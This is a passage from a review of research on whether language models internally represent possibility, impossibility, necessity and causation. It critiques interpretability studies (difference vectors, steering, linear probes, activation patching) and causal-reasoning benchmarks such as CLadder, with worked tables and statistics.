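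The labels also complicate the comparison with earlier work. The titles of the Kauf and Michaelov papers both contain the word "impossible", but Lepori and colleagues classify a laptop that buys a teacher as inconceivable. The earlier finding that the vectors overturned was therefore largely about events that Lepori and colleagues classify as inconceivable rather than impossible. Either label is defensible. A laptop in a fairy tale could have a bank account, which would make the purchase impossible only in the actual world. But a laptop that wants things and pays for them may no longer be what people mean by "laptop".

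### The break at 2 billion parameters

The vectors did worse in all the models below 2 billion parameters. In these models, the probabilities assigned to sentences distinguished probable sentences from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the smaller models have no single direction that reliably covers both abstract nouns in place of concrete ones and lifeless things in place of living ones. A small model may therefore encode that a cake cannot bake inside a sigh and that a laptop cannot buy anything, without encoding what the two failures have in common. In the larger models, a vector built from the first kind of failure also identified the second.

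The acquisition view predicts this sort of result, since a category should group together cases that differ in wording. But size may not be the only cause. Four of the six small models are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the larger models are all much newer. Newer models differ from GPT-2 in the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Comparing several sizes within one recent family would separate these two explanations better than comparing all eleven models.

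### The order in which the distinctions appear

Children come to distinguish improbable from impossible events only gradually, and Lepori and colleagues looked for a similar development in models. Using Hu's sentences, they compared models of different sizes, the layers within each of the larger models, and copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at successive stages of its training.

Each time, the vectors first separated inconceivable sentences from all the others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The models therefore found it hardest to distinguish the improbable from the impossible, which young children also have trouble doing.

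Part of this order would appear even if models represented only a single scale of plausibility. On such a scale, probable and impossible events are further apart than either is from improbable ones, so a noisy reading would separate them first. But a single scale doesn't explain why models distinguished impossible from inconceivable sentences, which are neighbours on it, before they distinguished probable from impossible ones. Inconceivable sentences must have some cue of their own. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the cue may be distributional, since verbs such as "buy" rarely have subjects such as "laptop" in text. In Hu's sentences, it could be as simple as an abstract noun.

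Hu and colleagues had found the same order when they followed surprisal through training. They saw no substantial change in surprisal with model size, but the internal vectors clearly improved as models grew. Larger models may therefore hold information about modality that a test of their probabilities alone would miss.

### How well the vectors predict people's answers

The accuracies reported so far all depend on labels that researchers chose, but ordinary participants do not always agree with those labels or with one another. Lepori and colleagues therefore asked whether the vectors could predict how a group of people would split when classifying a sentence.

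They described each sentence by three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each is the product of the sentence's hidden state with one vector: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible or impossible–inconceivable. A logistic regression then turned the three numbers into a predicted share of participants for each category k:

P(k) = exp(aₖ·x + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ·x + cⱼ).

For each sentence, Lepori and colleagues fitted the regression's weights aₖ and constants cₖ to people's answers to all the other sentences in the dataset, then predicted the answers to that sentence. They repeated the procedure with sentence probability in place of the vectors, and again with random directions and the main directions of variation.

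Some of Goulding's items show the difference between the methods. Each begins "Someone is about to", and adult participants said whether the event was possible. The hidden states and probabilities come from Gemma-2-9B.

| Event | Share of people who said "possible" | Prediction from vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
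| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| clean a car | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The probability predictions for staying awake hardly change between five hours and five years, evidently because the regression learned little from sentence probability. The vector predictions fall as people's answers do, but less steeply. Over the six items, they differ from the human share by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.37 for the probability predictions, although the probability predictions are slightly closer on the five-day item.

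A good prediction should also identify the sentences on which people disagree. Lepori and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ P(k) · log₂ P(k),

which for a yes-or-no question is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit if people split evenly. For staying awake five hours, five days and five years, people's answers have entropies of 0, 1.00 and 0.29 bits. The vector predictions have entropies of 0.33, 0.91 and 0.81. The five-day item comes out as the most contested in both, but the regression expected far more disagreement about five years than there was.

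Lepori and colleagues chose these six items as illustrations. Overall, the vectors fitted people's answers better than any baseline on all three datasets, as measured by correlation, squared error and the correlation between entropies. When participants chose among all four categories, dropping any one of the three vectors made the correlation and the squared error significantly worse. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence was "total nonsense", fewer vectors were enough.

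When the regression predicted people's answers for five days, its training data included their answers for five hours and five years, which made the prediction easier. It had too few weights to memorise those answers, but holding out all three items together would have been a stricter test. The regression also tests how well a fitted combination of vectors predicts people's answers, not whether the model would give those answers itself.

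The five-day item also shows that expert labels and popular judgement can differ. Volunteers have stayed awake for longer than five days, so the event is possible by the experts' definition, and 47 per cent of participants were wrong about it. A feature that tracked real possibility perfectly would therefore be further from the human average than the one in Gemma-2-9B. Whether it would count as the human category depends on whether that category is what people judge possible or what is actually possible, which is what they are trying to judge. Lepori and colleagues' results support a match with what people judge possible.

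### What else the vectors correlate with

Lepori and colleagues also compared the three vectors with people's ratings of sentences to see what the vectors track. The ratings included how likely an event is, how grammatical the sentence is and how easily people can picture it. Many came from a set of 2,000 short, varied sentences not written to test modality.

The probable–improbable vector gave the clearest result, correlating closely with how likely people thought an event was and less closely with any other rating. The improbable–impossible vector, which matters most for telling the impossible from the unlikely, correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of imagining, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. Lepori and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to say what separates possible from impossible events for a model. The result is also consistent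 with the word-pattern view, because a vector that partly tracks grammaticality is partly tracking the form of the sentence.

The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easily people could picture a sentence and with whether it made them think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues propose that people may separate the two categories by trying to imagine the event, which psychologists could test on participants. For example, one can more or less picture a cake in a freezer coming out baked, but not a cake inside a sigh. David Hume similarly connected what people can conceive with what is possible.

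The impossible–inconceivable vector may merely separate abstract nouns from concrete ones, which would produce the same correlations. In the sentences used to derive it, inconceivable events involve abstract things such as sighs and yesterdays, while impossible events involve concrete things such as fires and freezers. The vectors that separate probable and improbable sentences from inconceivable ones also worked on sentences about laptops and microscopes, which is evidence against this explanation for those vectors. The impossible–inconceivable vector had no such test. Comparing sentences about the same concrete object, such as a freezer baking a cake and a freezer wanting one, would help to show which distinction it tracks.

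### Steering towards the impossible

In Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), Lepori describes interpretability as "something like neuroscience for AI systems". When neuroscientists find that brain activity differs between two conditions, they still have to ask whether the difference contributes to behaviour. The same question applies to the vectors, and Lepori and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that the vectors do contribute to the model's behaviour.

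The researchers wrote 30 openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a", and had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B continue them. To steer the models, they took a vector pointing from probable towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable, multiplied it by 5, and added it to the hidden state of every token at the chosen layer. Without steering, Gemma's continuations of the example above included a spoon and a bottle of milk. The improbable vector produced pizza, the impossible vector a new song and a video game, and the inconceivable vector a smile.

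Other examples are less convincing. The impossible vector led Gemma to describe measuring furniture with a laser, which people often do. The inconceivable vector led Llama to describe hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club.

To measure the effect of steering, they computed how surprising the unsteered model would find the steered continuations. In both models, surprisal was lowest without steering and rose from the improbable vector to the impossible one to the inconceivable one. Hu and colleagues found the same order for written sentences, but surprisal is a poor measure of success here. The case for the vectors is that they track something other than sentence probability, and surprisal measures sentence probability. Pushing hidden states far in any direction would probably make a model's output more surprising, and the comparison was with no steering rather than with a random vector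 of the same length. People's labels for the continuations would have been more informative. Even with those labels, steering would show only that the vectors can affect a model's output, not that the model normally relies on them.

### Contradictions and paradoxes

Some things are impossible whatever the laws of nature are, such as a square circle or an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for a trace of such cases in Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model with about 4 billion parameters.

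The study used 17 philosophical cases. Each had a standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same topic, for a total of 85 prompts. For example, the control for the square circle was "A square is drawn inside a circle." Gemma had to classify each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined. "Underdetermined" meant that the statement raised an open conceptual question, such as whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship.

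Gemma gave the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts, or 55.3 per cent. It labelled 58 prompts as paradoxes, including 31 of the 32 real paradoxes, half of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. If the labels are reduced to "coherent" and "not coherent", its accuracy rises to 82.4 per cent, but always answering "not coherent" would have scored 80 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, corrects for this. Gemma correctly classified 92.6 per cent of the incoherent statements and 41.2 per cent of the coherent ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

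Lee then trained linear probes to separate coherent from incoherent statements, using the hidden state of the last token before Gemma began to answer. Lee kept all five versions of a case in the same set, either training or test, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a reworded training example. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 at the input, before the first layer, to a peak of 0.79 at layer 18. A classifier given only the prompt's length reached 0.54, and classifiers based on words or word fragments reached at most 0.52. Lee also shuffled the labels within each case 1,999 times. After correction for examining 35 depths, the probability of a peak at least this high under shuffled labels was about 0.018.

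So Gemma's hidden states held more information about coherence than its answers reflected, much as the difference vectors held more information about modality than sentence probabilities did. But Lee points out a serious confound. Every coherent statement in the study is a control and every incoherent one is a philosophical puzzle or a rewording of one, so coherence always matches the statement's role in the experiment. The control about a square inside a circle is in plain English, while the contradiction it is paired with, about one plane figure that is perfectly square and perfectly circular "in the same geometric respect", reads like academic philosophy. A probe could learn to detect that style, and the word-based classifiers might miss it if different puzzles convey it in different words. Adding coherent statements in the same laborious style, such as one about a figure that is both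 a perfect square and a perfect rectangle, would help to rule this out.

Lee also found some candidate features using a sparse autoencoder at layer 12. One was active for about 9 per cent of the paradoxes and for nothing else. But that is only three of 32 prompts, and Lee selected and inspected the features on the same sentences. Lee does not claim to have found a concept of impossibility. The 17 cases do not all fail in the same way, so one concept might not cover them.

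### The gap on necessity

Kant's table lists necessity beside possibility, and none of the four categories that Lepori and colleagues use corresponds to it. Logicians define each notion by means of the other. Writing □ for "necessarily", ◇ for "possibly" and ¬ for "not",

□p = ¬◇¬p.

Something is necessary if its opposite is impossible. To represent necessity, a model with a feature for impossibility would also have to combine that feature with negation in the right way. It could represent "fire chills drinks" as impossible and still represent "fire never chills drinks" as an ordinary fact rather than a necessary one.

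One approach is to compare statements that are false but might have been true, such as "Paris is in Italy", with statements that could not have been true, such as "Some bachelors are married". Lee gave Gemma contradictions, which are also impossible, but compared them with coherent statements rather than ordinary falsehoods. The study therefore leaves open whether Gemma represents impossibility as anything more than falsehood.

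Neither Lepori and colleagues nor Lee compares necessary truths with contingent ones, which could have been false. Such a test would need pairs like "Eight is greater than seven" and "The number of planets is greater than seven". Both are true, but the solar system could have had fewer planets. The existing vectors would help little, because they run from the commonplace to the senseless and would probably put both sentences at the commonplace end. The test would also need to control for familiarity, because textbook examples of necessary truths, such as "No bachelor is married", are much more common in print than most contingent facts.

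Most of the evidence on necessity concerns how models answer questions. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) wrote 24,000 yes-or-no questions about simple arguments. In one type, the model is told that Jane is watching a show, John is reading a book, or both, and that Jane is not watching a show. It has to say whether it follows that John is reading. Other versions put the same argument in terms of what is possible or what is certain.

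All twelve models did better with possibility than with necessity. Llama-3-70B put 84 per cent of its probability on the right answer for possibility and 55 per cent for necessity. Models also leaned towards "yes" in questions about possibility and towards "no" in questions about necessity. People showed a smaller gap in the same direction, answering 64 per cent correctly for possibility and 57 per cent for necessity. The form of the argument is the same in each version, so a reasoner who attended only to form would show no gap. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may do better.

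A harder test is whether a model can reason with a notion of necessity that someone has just specified. Logicians define such a notion with rules about which possible worlds are accessible from which, since only accessible worlds count in deciding what is necessary. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) presents each problem twice, with one rule changed so that the right answer changes from yes to no.

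In one of their problems, a statement p is true at the current world, and the model has to say whether every accessible world can reach a world where p is true. In symbols, the question is whether □◇p follows from p. If access works in both directions, the answer is yes, because every accessible world can reach the current world, where p is true.

Suppose instead that every world has access to itself and that any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. Let the first world have access to a second world, where p is false, and let the second have access only to itself. Both rules hold, but no world where p is true can be reached from the second, so the answer is no.

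Their main test has 160 such pairs, half about access between worlds and half about whether objects can appear or disappear from one world to the next. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right. For each rule, the correct answer is "yes" as often as "no", so a model that used only the rule could score at most 50 per cent. Random answers would score 25 per cent, and always giving the same answer would score zero.

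| Model | Access rules (%) | Object rules (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning | 91.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 |

The first five rows are for models that had to answer immediately. Scores below 25 per cent mean that a model often gave the same answer to both versions, as though the rule had not changed. Many of Claude Sonnet 5's failures were answers in the wrong format. When both of its answers were readable, it got 89.7 per cent of the pairs right.

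When Andrieu and Sileo let DeepSeek V4 Flash reason before answering, its score on the same prompts rose from 4.4 to 88.1 per cent. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may still be able to do the task, which is a reason not to infer from such failures that it lacks a modal notion. Some errors remained even with reasoning, and a plausible derivation could still rely on a rule that the problem had not stated.

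When Andrieu and Sileo left out the access rules, the models' answers mostly fitted one of the textbook logics. The models therefore seem to have default assumptions about necessity and trouble setting them aside. The wording of the rules also affected scores. On a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38 per cent when the prompt named the conditions in English, 6 per cent when it spelled them out as relations between worlds, and 44 per cent when it gave them in a formal notation.

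Many people with no training in logic would do badly on these problems, even though they know that two and two must make four. Andrieu and Sileo therefore made no comparison with people. They examined only the models' answers, so DeepSeek V4 Flash could have a feature for necessity that it applies when it has time to reason, or it could work through the rules about worlds one by one without connecting them to what must be true.

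## Whether models represent causes as more than associations

When a text reports that smoking gave a man lung cancer, a language model could identify the cause without representing causation itself. It could use the correlation between smoking and lung cancer, the order of the events, the order in which the sentence mentions them, or the many other texts it has learned from that say smoking causes cancer. A test of whether the model represents causation needs cases in which these clues are missing or point to the wrong cause.

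### Order of mention and order in time

Order of mention is the easiest clue to remove, because English allows either event to come first, as in "It rained, so the road was wet" and "The road was wet because it had rained". Changing the verb can also change which person seems to be the cause, even when the names stay in the same order. People who have to continue "Gary scared Anna because" tend to write about Gary, but after "Gary feared Anna because" they tend to write about Anna. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and Vicuna are sensitive to the same biases. Gary comes first in both sentences, so the models were not simply treating the first person named as the cause. But they could have learned a regularity of wording, namely which of the two people the explanation usually concerns after each verb.

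Temporal order is harder to separate from causation, since causes don't come after their effects. A test needs cases where one event follows another without being caused by it, as a storm follows a falling barometer. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) proposes a rule for working out which of two sequences of events caused the other. The rule compares how probable the events are under each causal direction and picks the direction that makes them more probable. The paper argues that this captures an asymmetry in how causes produce data, not merely which events came earlier. However, the rule assumes that one sequence directly causes the other, so it would have to pick a direction even for the barometer and the storm.

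A stricter test is whether a probe for causes can separate sentences such as "The barometer fell, and then the storm came" and "The air pressure fell, and then the storm came." Both report the same order in time, but only the second names a cause. The probe should separate many such pairs, including pairs about subjects it was not trained on.

### Questions with made-up facts

CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to test causal reasoning separately from causal knowledge. It generates yes-or-no questions from templates and calculates the correct answers from a formal model of what affects what. Each question includes the causal relations and probabilities needed to answer it, so *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a closed test.

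The questions cover all three of Pearl's kinds: associational, interventional and counterfactual. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) gives an interventional example, whether making students drink coffee would improve their marks. Its counterfactual example is whether Bob, who drank coffee and scored 85 per cent, would have scored less without it. In Ned Hall's terms, the first example concerns dependence between types of event and the second concerns dependence between single events, but neither concerns how coffee produces a mark.

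One item directly tests whether a model can tell a cause from a correlation. In its scenario, talent and hard work both affect admission to an elite institution, and the correlation between them among those admitted is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects how hard someone works.

The answer is no, because the correlation comes from the selection. Suppose that half of all applicants are talented, half work hard, and the two traits are independent. If the institution admits everyone with at least one of these traits, then everyone admitted without talent works hard, but only half of the talented ones do. Statisticians call this collider bias. Talent and hard work both lead to admission, so looking only at admitted people creates a correlation between them. In the case of chocolate and Nobel prizes, by contrast, two effects are correlated because they share a cause.

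Other items contradict common sense. The program replaces one variable with an unrelated one, so a question may include the premise that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of people with pointed ears and 20 per cent of people with round ears have such deposits, and the question is whether giving someone pointed ears would make deposits more likely. The correct answer is yes, because the premises are to be taken as true. A third version replaces all the variables with nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet".

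In 2023, GPT-4 answered 70.4 per cent of the questions correctly when Jin and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 9,866 freshly generated questions. They also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, including their length, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words such as "increase" occurred.

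| System | All questions (%) | Collider questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 |
| Random forest on surface features | 86.8 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 95.2 per cent on the anti-commonsense items that Jin and colleagues released, slightly higher than on the new questions. CLadder questions are no longer harder for a model of this kind when they contradict common sense.

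The random forest's score shows that a high score proves little. For questions like the one about ears, comparing two probabilities and checking whether the question says "more" or "less" nearly always gives the right answer. Someone who confused causation with correlation would answer the same way, so these questions do not test whether a model can tell them apart. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background and the causal relations from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities that the answer depended on, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

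Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned the program's patterns. The results on collider questions do not fit this explanation well. In CLadder, the answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no for these questions, and the random forest got all of them right. A model that had learned the program's patterns should find them among the easiest, yet GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got three in ten wrong. So it does not seem to have fully learned this pattern or to distinguish causes from correlations reliably.

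Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, close to guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1 per cent. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the commercial models' success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But it is odd that GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did as badly as GPT-3.5, and the prompt's requirement for one-word answers may have contributed to the low scores.

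### Remembered causal facts

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, measured how much familiar names help models. They changed only the variable names in CLadder questions, replacing "smoking" with X₁ and "cancer" with X₂, for example. A model that reasoned only from the stated facts would give the same answers. Average accuracy on interventional questions fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent across five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The drop was largest where people have strong causal beliefs, at 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for smoking. Replacing the names in questions that already used nonsense words made almost no difference. In nine larger models, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on average.

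Accuracy on observational questions did not fall, and Yu and Zhou conclude from this that placeholders don't make questions harder in general. But that accuracy started at 50.8 per cent, so it had almost no room to fall. The results with nonsense words are better evidence, because they show that the loss depends on placeholders replacing familiar names.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models on sets of causal questions drawn from older and newer texts. The newer the texts, the worse the models did. This would be expected if models partly remember the causal facts they have read, though the newer questions may also have been harder.

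### A probe for the direction of causation

These studies examine models' answers, but a model might represent causes without using that representation when it answers. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, therefore looked at hidden states. They used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and one model each from the Mistral and DeepSeek families. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, using only CLadder items that agree with common sense, then applied it without further training to 80 items that contradict common sense.

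In every model, the probe's accuracy in recovering the answer that the stated facts support was at least 0.969. The accuracy of the models' own yes-or-no answers was only 0.350 to 0.525. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the direction of causation but fall back on common sense when they answer.

The second half of this conclusion is doubtful. A model that fell back on common sense would do well on ordinary items and badly on anti-commonsense ones. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.7 per cent on the ordinary items and 50.0 per cent on the anti-commonsense ones, which looks more like guessing on both. Two of the models answered "yes" to every anti-commonsense item, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "yes" to only 19 per cent of them. It is also unclear what the commonsense answer would be. Ding and Zhang's example is a world in which smoking prevents lung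 cancer, the opposite of the commonsense view. In the items that Vamosi describes, such as the one about ear shape, the commonsense view is only that there is no effect.

### What the probe may be reading

Ding and Zhang define their paired prompts as differing in words that flip the answer, such as "cause" and "prevent" or "vaccinated" and "not vaccinated". But they describe their procedure as pairing the question of whether c causes e with the question of whether e causes c. They describe the erasure experiment the same way, and an appendix lists the probe's commonsense data as 80 forward and 80 reverse questions. The main experiments therefore seem to have used pairs that swap cause and effect, and no reported result is clearly tied to the other kind of pair.

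The scores fit this reading. The probe's accuracy of 0.969 is impossible on 80 questions, since 77 right answers would give 0.963 and 78 would give 0.975, but 155 out of 160 gives 0.969. The probe's scores therefore seem to cover both questions in each pair. The scores for the models' answers seem to cover only one question per pair, because "yes" was correct for 47.5 per cent of the questions, and it would have been correct for exactly half if both questions in each pair, which have opposite answers, had been included. If so, the gap between the two sets of scores is partly due to a difference in the tasks.

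The swap also makes it hard to tell what the probe detects. For example, a prompt might state that ear shape affects tar deposits. The forward question, "Does ear shape affect tar deposits?", follows the stated direction, names the two things in the same order as the statement, and has the answer "yes". The reverse question, "Do tar deposits affect ear shape?", differs in all three ways. A program that only compared the order of the names would get both right. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is "partly confounded with question format" and rely on further controls to support their claim.

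Probes scored about 0.30 to 0.36 lower on random labels than on the real labels in a version of the random-label control, which tests whether probes memorise words. But both members of a pair received the same random label, so the control cannot detect a probe that compares the order of names.

The best controls use six kinds of prompt, with 24 examples of each:

- a direct cause, described without causal words
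- a common cause of a and b
- a correlation with no causal link
- causal wording that conflicts with the stated evidence
- a direct cause and a common cause that give the same observed frequencies (two kinds)

The last two kinds differ only in the information the prompt gives about interventions. For example, in both stories b might accompany a in eight cases out of ten, but b becomes more common when someone brings a about in only one story. Comparing these two kinds comes closest to testing what Pearl means by a cause.

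In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe classified every example of all six kinds correctly. It was therefore not just detecting words such as "causes", and within these prompts it separated direct causes from correlations with the same frequencies. However, the correct answer was "yes" for every direct cause and "no" for everything else, and the model answered every question correctly, so a probe that detected only the answer the model was about to give would also have had a perfect score. The controls also did not reproduce the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers, because both were always correct.

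Other results count against polarity as the whole explanation. When Ding and Zhang left both of the matched kinds out of the probe's training, the probe recognised only 2 of the 24 direct causes in them, although the model still answered every one correctly. A probe that detected either the coming answer or causal direction in general should have worked on these too, so this one had probably learned something more specific to the wording of its training prompts. In an earlier set of prompts, which Ding and Zhang consider ambiguous, the probe had classified all 20 examples of a common cause as direct causes.

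Changing the wording of the CLadder questions had a similar effect. Probes trained on one of five wordings and tested on another had an average accuracy of 0.672. Accuracy was 0.838 when the probe was trained on the original wording and tested on a passive one, but 0.500, chance level, when the two were swapped. If the passive questions named the effect first, as in "Are tar deposits affected by ear shape?", a probe that used only the order of the names should have scored below chance on them, so order is probably not the whole explanation either.

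The most favourable result for the acquisition view is that a probe trained on CLadder also worked on CounterBench, where the names are nonsense. At layer 24 of the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 0.844 on one set of questions and 0.913 on another. At layer 16 it was only 0.506 and 0.606, and Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after seeing the results. It therefore seems that the probe uses some cue that is not tied to particular stories, but these experiments do not show that the cue is causal direction.

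Questions that change one thing at a time would help test a probe for causal direction. "Is it false that ear shape affects tar deposits?" reverses only the answer to the original question, and "Do tar deposits result from ear shape?" reverses only the order of the names. The causal direction is the same in all three questions, so the probe should give the same result for each.

### Erasing, moving and replacing the signal

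Ding and Zhang also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model uses what they had found. They took the main direction along which the hidden states of paired prompts differ, erased it at layer 27, and measured how far the model's predictions for the two prompts still diverged. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t)),

where p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token t after the two prompts. It is zero if the predictions are identical. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 after one prompt and 0.4 after the other, and "no" the rest, the divergence would be 0.081.

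Across 30 pairs of commonsense prompts, erasing the direction reduced the divergence by 96.3 per cent. In the invented example, that would leave probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48. Erasing a direction derived from nonsense items reduced the divergence by 31.7 per cent, and erasing a random direction hardly changed it.

Almost all of the difference between the two predictions therefore depends on this direction, but that doesn't show that the direction represents causation. The researchers derived it from differences between paired prompts of the same sort, and they describe layer 27 as the model's last block. Only a final normalisation and the output layer come after it. Erasing the main difference between two hidden states there should make the predictions alike whatever that difference represents, even if it is only a leaning towards "yes".

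Ding and Zhang next changed only the hidden state's coordinate along the direction. This coordinate averaged 26.25 for commonsense items and 24.09 for anti-commonsense items. Setting it to 26.25 for all the anti-commonsense items changed accuracy from 50.0 to 51.2 per cent, and raising it further to 33.83 gave 48.7 per cent. They treat this as no detectable effect. The test was weak because it moved every item towards the same value whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". The method as they describe it would instead give each item the value from its own paired prompt, which would have been more informative.

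Finally, they replaced the whole hidden state at layer 27. For each of 42 anti-commonsense items the model had got wrong, they copied in the state from a commonsense item it had got right, usually one with the same causal structure. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57.1 per cent). Copying in states from random items corrected 31.0 per cent, adding the average difference between the two sets of items corrected 19.0 per cent, and putting back an item's own state corrected none.

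Ding and Zhang conclude that the copied state is enough to correct more than half of the errors. But if layer 27 is the last block, replacing its final state makes the model give the other item's answer. Copying the state from a question about smoking could then correct an error about ear shape just because both answers were "yes", and the 57.1 per cent would be the share of pairs whose correct answers happened to match. Patching at an earlier layer, with donor items that have the same causal direction but the opposite answer, would avoid this problem.

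Ding and Zhang argue that the answer format is at fault. When they asked the 7-billion-parameter model whether c caused e, it answered "yes" for only 26.3 per cent of the anti-commonsense items, but it chose "c → e" over "e → c" for 98.8 per cent. The correct arrow was always option A, but a general preference for the first option can't explain the result by itself, since the model chose option A less than half the time when the options were "yes" and "no". Both arrows state that one thing causes the other, so the choice between them can't show whether the model separates causation from correlation. The model could also have picked the arrow that matched the order of the names in the story.

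### Causing, enabling and preventing

*The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of theory about causes. Counterfactual theories define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened, and probabilistic theories define it as something that changes the effect's probability. CLadder draws on both ideas. The third kind, force dynamics, comes from the linguist Leonard Talmy and describes causation in terms of pushing, resisting, overcoming resistance and removing obstacles. It is much closer than the other two to Hall's notion of production and to what people report when they watch one of Michotte's squares launch another.

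*Guided Generation of Cause and Effect* (2021) lists three main kinds of causation in this tradition: cause, enable and prevent.

| Kind | Example | Was the gate inclined to shut? | Did it shut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A gust blew the gate shut | No | Yes |
| Enable | Fresh oil let the gate swing shut | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent | A wedge kept the gate from shutting | Yes | No |

If either the gust or the oil had been missing, the gate would have stayed open. A feature that tracked only dependence would therefore represent causing and enabling the same way. CLadder's questions can distinguish factors that raise the chance of an effect from factors that lower it, but not causing from enabling.

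*CRAFT* (2020), a set of questions about videos of moving objects, sorts causal verbs into three groups: "cause", "stimulate" and "trigger"; "enable", "help" and "allow"; and "prevent", "keep", "hold", "block" and "hinder". To decide which kind of event a video shows, a system has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A language model given a written description of the event could rely on the verb instead.

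Verbs do not match kinds of causal relation one to one. *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016) marks "help", "let" and "leave" as ambiguous signs of enabling, and "keep", "save" and "stop" as ambiguous signs of preventing. An experimenter can therefore keep the verb and change the situation. For example, "The gate stood wide open, and a push shut it" describes causing, while "The gate was swinging shut but had stuck, and a push shut it" is closer to enabling. If a difference vector built from such pairs also separated pairs about medicines or laws, that would be evidence that the model represents a difference between causing and enabling, beyond differences in verbs or in whether one event depends on another.

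### How people pick out a cause

People treat only some of the things an outcome depends on as its causes. Suppose a bridge can carry one lorry but not two, and a sign tells drivers from the north to wait. A driver from the north ignores the sign, two lorries meet on the bridge, and it collapses. The bridge would have held if either driver had stayed off it, so the collapse depends on both, but many people would say that the driver from the north caused it.

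*MoCa* (2023) compares people and language models on stories of this sort. In one, several events contribute to the outcome, but Billy has broken a rule and Suzy has not. The paper draws on earlier research finding that people often pick as the cause the event that violates a norm. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes prescriptive norms (moral standards, laws, policies, or the way a machine is supposed to work) from descriptive norms (what is statistically typical). People tend to see abnormal events as more causal than normal ones. They are also more likely to name actions than omissions as causes, and the order of events influences their judgement.

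The preference for actions over omissions complicates any comparison with Hall's notion of dependence, which covers both. Similarly, if people's judgements depend partly on which event came first, a feature sensitive to temporal order may match the human category better than one that ignores it.

CLadder and the stories in *MoCa* therefore set different standards. CLadder's correct answers follow from a formal model in which breaking a rule has no special importance. A language model that applied this standard to the bridge case would give the two drivers equal weight and disagree with most people. Another language model might agree with people only because texts about accidents tend to mention whoever broke the rules.

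Experimenters could use the bridge story to test whether a causal feature tracks dependence or what people call the cause. If it tracks dependence, it should respond equally to both drivers. If it tracks what people call the cause, it should respond more strongly to the driver from the north, and the difference should disappear when the story has no sign.

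## Whether models distinguish things, kinds, stuff and properties

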